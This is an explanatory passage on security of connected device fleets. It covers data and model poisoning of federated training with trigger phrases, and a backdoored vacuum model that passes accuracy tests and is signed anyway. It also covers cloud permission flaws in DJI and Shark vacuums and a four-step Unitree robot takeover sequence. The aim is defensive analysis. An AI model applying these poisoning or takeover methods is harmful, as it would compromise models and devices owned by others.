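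Attestation can fail even when the chip works correctly. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that an attacker can divert a connection meant for a genuine TEE to a compromised machine without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

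### Poisoned uploads

Daly and colleagues describe no defence of their own against poisoned uploads, so what follows is inference from how the system works.

The new design should stop the crudest form of model poisoning, in which a hijacked phone writes its own model update. The phone now uploads text, and the program in the TEE computes the gradient, so an attacker can achieve only what some text would produce. The program also does the clipping, so the attacker can't skip it. This leaves no obvious way to carry out model replacement. Intel's OpenFL has a similar aim but puts TEEs in the clients, where they can prove which code computed each update.

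Data poisoning remains possible because the encryption doesn't show that a person typed the text. Someone who hijacks a phone can fill an upload with invented sentences that each contain a trigger phrase. The server in the old system might never select that phone, whereas the Japanese run included every upload in the training. However, each upload could fill only one or two of the 19.5 million places, so it had little weight, and an attacker would need many hijacked phones or Sybil devices.

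Google's staff can't look for such text because they can't read the uploads. The approved program could filter the uploads inside the TEE using the actual sentences, which aren't available to filters on model updates. If the filter's code appeared in the public log, attackers could test their sentences against it beforehand. A filter that examines each user's data separately could stay secret, because the system lets engineers load such code at run time. Code that compares users with one another to find coordinated false accounts would probably have to be in the open part of the program.

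If Google discovered a backdoor after training, it could not decrypt the uploads to find the source, and once the keys expired, no program could either.

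## Taking over a fleet through its cloud service, radio links or releases

Secure hardware can protect the data that devices upload, but it doesn't protect the devices from the commands and software they receive. In 2026, researchers found that one missing check on a robot maker's servers could expose thousands of robots in people's homes.

### Identity and permission

A server that receives a request has to check who sent it (authentication) and what that sender may read or change (authorisation). Authentication usually relies on a password, a token or a certificate (a file that, together with a secret key, proves a device's identity).

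Home routers normally block connections from outside, so an owner who is away can't reach a robot vacuum directly. Instead, the phone and the vacuum both connect to a server called a message broker, which passes messages between them. Many makers use MQTT, a simple protocol in which the sender files each message under a topic. Vacuum 101 might report its battery level under "vacuum/101/status" and receive commands under "vacuum/101/command".

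The broker should limit the owner of vacuum 101 to topics that begin with "vacuum/101". If it checks only the login, the same owner can read "vacuum/102/status", or use a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every topic. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the broker decrypts each message and passes it to anyone its rules allow to read it.

### DJI's Romo vacuums

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller. He used the coding assistant Claude Code to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers, then wrote his own app, which logged in with his vacuum's token. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026), DJI's message broker had no access controls on topics, so it also gave him other owners' messages.

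*The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a Verge article reprinted by Digitpatrox, describes a live demonstration that its reporter watched. In nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages. Including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, the total passed 10,000 devices. Given only the serial number of a review unit at the home of the reporter's colleague, Azdoufal could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the home.

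Azdoufal controlled far fewer devices than he could see. He said he had tested remote driving and live video with a friend, and he showed the reporter his own vacuum's camera feed without entering its security PIN. DJI had already restricted access by the time of the demonstration, so he could not drive the review unit or use its camera or microphone. Sims writes in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* that Azdoufal could bypass the PIN on any device, but the demonstration showed this only for his own. The missing check may well have allowed control of every Romo before DJI restricted it, but nobody tested that on strangers' vacuums.

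DJI says it found the fault itself in late January and fixed it on its servers with patches on 8 and 10 February, so owners had nothing to install. The first patch did not reach every server. About half an hour before the demonstration, a spokesperson told The Verge that DJI had fixed the issue the previous week. DroneXL (2026) reported that at least one other vulnerability remained open on 17 February. DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused customer data, and attributed nearly all the unusual activity to researchers, with "only a handful of potential exceptions".

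DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, written after the fix, lists three security certifications that Romo already held, including one for the EU's rules on radio equipment. Such certificates seem to be weak evidence that permissions on the maker's servers are secure.

### Shark's vacuums

The Shark case, which a researcher known as tokay0 published in July 2026, was more serious because the same kind of fault let him run commands on a vacuum. Shark vacuums connect to a broker on Amazon's cloud service, each with its own certificate. The researcher opened a vacuum he owned and copied its certificate. That certificate's permissions covered every device the broker served in that cloud region, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026).

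Amazon's cloud stores a small document describing each device's state, and Shark's software ran one field of that document as a command with full privileges. Anyone who could write to another vacuum's document could therefore take over that vacuum. The researcher did this to a second vacuum he bought as a target, and watched through its camera while it drove around.

The second model's certificate was correctly restricted, so it could not be used to attack other vacuums, but the model was still vulnerable to commands sent with the first certificate. The second model's firmware was several years newer, and the researcher concludes that Shark had corrected the permissions for new vacuums without replacing the certificates of old ones. A fleet with millions of correctly configured devices can still be vulnerable to an attacker who buys one old unit second-hand.

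Over 24 hours in one region, the researcher counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices (44%) sent a reply associated with the command feature. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* says they answered a command probe, while The Hacker News says only that they emitted the reply. Either way, a reply suggests that a vacuum would run a command, but it doesn't show that anyone took it over.

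| | Devices observed | Further evidence | Control shown in tests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | About 6,700, or over 10,000 with power stations | Status and floor plan from a reviewer's vacuum | The researcher's own vacuum, and by his account a test with a friend | Server patches on 8 and 10 February 2026 |
| Shark | 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region | 673,816 command-related replies | A second vacuum the researcher had bought | Cloud fix on 20 July 2026 |

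SharkNinja, the maker, received the details on 11 March and fixed the fault 131 days later, about a week after publication. It says it has "completely addressed" the vulnerability. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports no public evidence that criminals used it. In 2024, however, hackers used another route to take over Ecovacs vacuums in several US cities, chasing pets with them and shouting slurs through their speakers. Malwarebytes reports that only the phone app checked the PIN on those vacuums, so an attacker who bypassed the app also bypassed the check.

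Operators can prevent the DJI and Shark faults with fairly ordinary measures. The broker can insert the connecting device's identity into each permission, so that vacuum 101's certificate never gives access to vacuum 102's topics. Amazon sells an auditing service that flags the fault in Shark's permissions and rates it as critical. Before each release, an operator can also log in as a test device and confirm that requests for another device's data fail. Dividing the fleet into regions limits the damage if a permission check is missing. In Shark's case, a stolen certificate worked in only one region. A maker could also leave out the feature that runs arbitrary commands, though its engineers would lose a quick way to repair faulty vacuums remotely.

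### Spread from robot to robot

Owners usually send a new robot the wi-fi password from a phone over Bluetooth, which gives anyone nearby a way in. In September 2025 researchers published UniPwn, a set of flaws in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree models. The robots shared one fixed encryption key, so a person who extracted it from one robot could attack any other within range. Andreas Makris, one of the researchers, was concerned that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a robot dog with these flaws, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

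The attack that Olivier Laflamme published on 27 August 2026 targeted the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid, and had to recover a separate key for each robot. Separate keys should have stopped an attacker from reusing one robot's key on another, but Unitree's cloud service gave the keys away. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, describes the sequence:

1. A nearby device that has never paired with the robot asks for its key. The robot sends the key in encrypted form, which only Unitree's cloud can decrypt.
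2. The attacker logs in to the cloud with any free Unitree account and submits the encrypted key. The cloud checks the login but not whether the account owns that robot, and returns the usable key.
3. With the key, the attacker passes the robot's Bluetooth check and makes it join a wi-fi network that the attacker controls.
4. Flaws in the robot's own software then give the attacker full control of the computer that runs its motors, camera and speaker.

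A hijacked G1 can use its own Bluetooth radio to repeat these steps against another G1 in range. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), but tested the spread on only two, in one room.

Suppose each robot hijacked over Bluetooth comes within range of k vulnerable robots that the attack has not yet reached, and takes over each with probability p. The attack keeps growing only if k · p is above 1. With k = 1 and p = 0.5, an outbreak reaches an average of two robots, including the first, and dies out. In a warehouse with k = 6 and the same p, the number of newly hijacked robots would triple at each step until few vulnerable ones were left. Laflamme's test shows that p is above zero for one pair of robots, but it does not estimate k, which depends on how close together owners keep their robots. Most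 are probably too far apart for Bluetooth, though a laboratory or a trade fair could have many in one hall.

The spread also depended on Unitree's cloud, because the attack needed a new key for every robot. Unitree could therefore interrupt the spread centrally, and in July 2026 it added the missing ownership check. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the check blocks the exact sequence Laflamme demonstrated. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier.

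Fixing the flaws inside the robot requires new firmware. Modern Robotics says Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that this version reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked it. The published findings cover only the G1 EDU, and nobody has confirmed whether they apply to Unitree's other robots.

### How many known robot flaws have a fix

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known vulnerabilities in robots, drones and the AI software they run on 2 December 2026. It is separate from the older database described in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019).

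The group's first analysis uses data up to 16 November. Modern Robotics reports that 127 of the 255 records specific to robots, or 49.8%, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software. The other 128 may include flaws that a maker fixed without announcing it, so the true share of fixed flaws could be higher. Because the analysis counts flaws rather than machines, it doesn't measure how many owners have installed a published fix or how many robots an unfixed flaw could affect.

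An attacker could exploit 167 of the 255 robot flaws over a network without logging in or needing any action by the user. In the wider set of 1,134 assessed records, only eight describe flaws that an attacker must touch the hardware to exploit. The group judges that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but it has not demonstrated those attacks. VicOne, a security company with a commercial interest in robot security, helped build the database.

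Cloud flaws are often easier to fix than flaws in the robot, because the maker can protect the whole fleet by correcting one set of permissions. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a critical flaw in the software of Universal Robots' factory arms. The company published a patch, but each arm remains vulnerable until its owner installs it. The Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE also lists three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use. One lets anybody on the robot's internal wi-fi open its control page without logging in, and INCIBE says nobody has reported a solution.

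### How a device checks a release

An attacker who controls the release channel doesn't need to find a flaw in each robot, because the robots install whatever arrives through it. The basic protection is a digital signature. The publisher calculates a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and every device carries the matching public key. If anyone alters the file on the way, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one, and the device doesn't install it.

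A single signing key leaves two problems. If a thief copies it, every device will accept the thief's software. And an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker could send it again and reopen the flaw. The Update Framework (TUF), a design that grew out of academic work published in 2010, addresses both by dividing the job among four keys or groups of keys:

| Role | What it signs | Where the operator keeps the key | What a thief could do with this key alone |
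|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Offline, usually split among several people | Replace the other keys and then sign anything |
| Targets | The name, size and fingerprint of each release file | Preferably offline | Sign a malicious file, but not get devices to accept it without the next two keys |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the lists that belong together | Often on a server | Very little |
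| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest | On a server, because it has to sign often | Hide a new release for a while by repeating the old statement |

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because the server needs it every day, but it is also among the least useful to a thief. The operator can require signatures from several people, such as any three of five, before devices accept a change to the root list.

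TUF prevents rollback with version numbers. A device remembers the highest version it has accepted and refuses anything lower. An operator that wants to withdraw a bad model and return to the previous one therefore has to issue a new list of files that points to the old model and has a higher version number, rather than resend the old list.

Uptane, first published in 2016, adapts TUF to cars. A car contains dozens of small computers from different suppliers, and a release for the brakes of one model could be dangerous in another. Uptane uses two servers, an image repository and a director. The image repository holds the approved software and keeps its most important keys offline. The director stays online and selects the software each car should install, based on a signed report of what the car already has. A computer that performs the full check installs a file only if signed records from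 both servers list it. An intruder who takes over the director can still choose a harmful combination of genuine releases, but cannot introduce software that the image repository never approved. The least powerful computers in the car may check only the director's signature, so they get less protection.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Signatures don't stop an operator from accidentally breaking its own fleet. CrowdStrike's attack-detection software runs deep inside Windows, and the company frequently sends it small files that describe new threats. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty one. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

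CrowdStrike's own analysis found that the new file used 21 input values, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Tests had never exposed the mismatch because earlier files accepted any value in that position, and an error in a separate checking program let the new file through.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to download the correction reliably. Staff had to restart many of them by hand and delete the file. A genuine file sent through CrowdStrike's normal channel had caused as much disruption as a ransomware gang could have caused only by breaking into thousands of organisations.

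Customers could keep the main CrowdStrike program one or two versions behind, but that setting did not apply to the threat files, which went to everyone at once. The company has since begun to stage them too. If a fault breaks a share q of devices, the chance that at least one fails among the first n to receive the release is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A fault like CrowdStrike's, which broke most of the machines that loaded the file, would show up among the first ten devices updated. If a fault breaks one device in 10,000, a first group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including a failure, compared with 99% for a group of 50,000. The group also has to resemble the rest of the fleet, since a test on new robots may miss a fault that affects only old ones.

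Releasing updates in stages also delays urgent fixes. Once a maker publishes a security patch, attackers can compare it with the old software to find the flaw, then attack devices that don't have the patch yet. An operator might send a fix to every device within hours if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, but spread an ordinary new model over weeks.

### A signed model can still contain a backdoor

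A valid signature shows that a file came from the holder of the key and has not changed since it was signed, but not whether anyone tampered with it beforehand. In 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into a product of the software company SolarWinds while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the product, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

The same applies to a learned model, which is also harder to inspect. The vacuum model with the green-sticker backdoor, described in the section on false data, passes the operator's accuracy tests, so the operator signs it. Every vacuum then correctly verifies the signature and installs the backdoor. An engineer can search the source code of ordinary software for an instruction that mentions the trigger, but a model consists of millions of parameters and contains no such instruction. Outsiders can also rebuild some software from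 source to check that the published file matches, but they usually can't retrain a model on private data and expect identical parameters.

Besides the finished model file, an operator could sign a record of the data, code and starting model used in training. A trusted execution environment could attest that the approved program ran. If the operator later discovered a backdoor, it could use the record to identify which releases came from the affected data. It could not tell from the record alone whether data had been poisoned.

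Signatures do protect against someone replacing the model later. Paganini reports that Laflamme listed swapping or backdooring the G1's onboard image-recognition models among the things a hijacker could do. A robot that checks the model's signature only when it downloads the file would miss either change. Checking again each time the robot loads the model would be safer, provided the hijacker can't also switch off the check.

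### When one flaw reaches much of a fleet

The limit of 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for hijacked clients depends on the attacker having to break into each device separately. With a flaw like Shark's, the attacker doesn't have to. The risk to shared models is still an inference, because nobody has reported poisoning one through such a flaw, and there is no public evidence that the affected Shark or DJI vacuums used federated learning.

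Suppose all the Shark vacuums observed in that region contributed to one model. An attacker limited to 0.01% of them would control 152. If every device that sent the command-related reply was open to attack, the attacker could control 673,816, or 4,440 times as many. With such a large share, practically every round of training would include hijacked vacuums, whichever clients the server selected.

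The defences would weaken to different degrees. If model updates are capped in length and weighted equally, the most an attacker can move the model in one round is proportional to the share of hijacked clients, so it would also be 4,440 times as large. The median and the trimmed mean need an honest majority. With 44% of the fleet hijacked, a round of 5,000 clients would almost certainly have one, but hijacked clients would outnumber honest ones in about one in six rounds of 50. Uneven data across clients adds an error that no robust rule can avoid in the worst case, and this error grows in proportion to the share of hijacked clients, according to the bound from Karimireddy and colleagues.

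The simulations that Shejwalkar and colleagues criticised as unrealistic assumed that attackers controlled about this share of devices. The criticism may still hold for phones, where each app runs in its own restricted area and a keyboard maker has no command that takes over the whole device. For robots controlled through one maker's cloud service, those older, more pessimistic simulations could be the better guide.

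Protections against false identities would also help less, since the hijacked devices are real, with real owners and long histories. If a broker accepts messages under any device's name and the operator trains on those messages, an attacker could forge the data without hijacking any devices.

As with phones, someone with this much access has easier ways to profit, such as spying through the cameras or demanding a ransom. But poisoning can outlast the flaw, which is an advantage for a patient attacker. Shark's flaw stayed open for at least 131 days, while federated training of a phone model takes one to ten. SharkNinja could remove the attacker's access by correcting its permissions, but that would not remove a backdoor from a model the company had already trained and released.

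An operator could reduce this risk by sending training data and commands over separate channels with different keys. After discovering a flaw that affects many devices, it could stop training, discard contributions made while the devices were exposed and return to an earlier checkpoint.

### Legal duties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products sold in the EU, including robot vacuums. It also covers cloud services that the maker provides and the product needs to function, so a broker like DJI's or Shark's should fall within it. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, giving a first warning within 24 hours. This duty does not cover flaws that researchers have demonstrated but attackers are not exploiting.

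The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to protect products against unauthorised access, fix vulnerabilities without delay and distribute patches securely. PYMNTS reports that they must also supply free security patches, generally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Malwarebytes doubts how well regulators could enforce them against a company in Shenzhen. Britain's product security law has banned default passwords on smart devices since April 2024, but neither the DJI flaw nor the Shark flaw involved a default password.

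Cars have their own rules in UN Regulations 155 and 156. Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to run a cybersecurity management system that covers the vehicle, its suppliers and the servers it relies on, and to report on its monitoring at least once a year. Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to protect the authenticity and integrity of software releases, record which software each approved vehicle type uses, and make sure that a failed installation leaves the car with its previous version or in a safe state. In the EU, both have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States does not apply them.

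Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing attacks on learning. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, with measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. For systems that keep learning after sale, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which have separate approval rules, and a phone keyboard or an ordinary robot vacuum is unlikely to count as high-risk.
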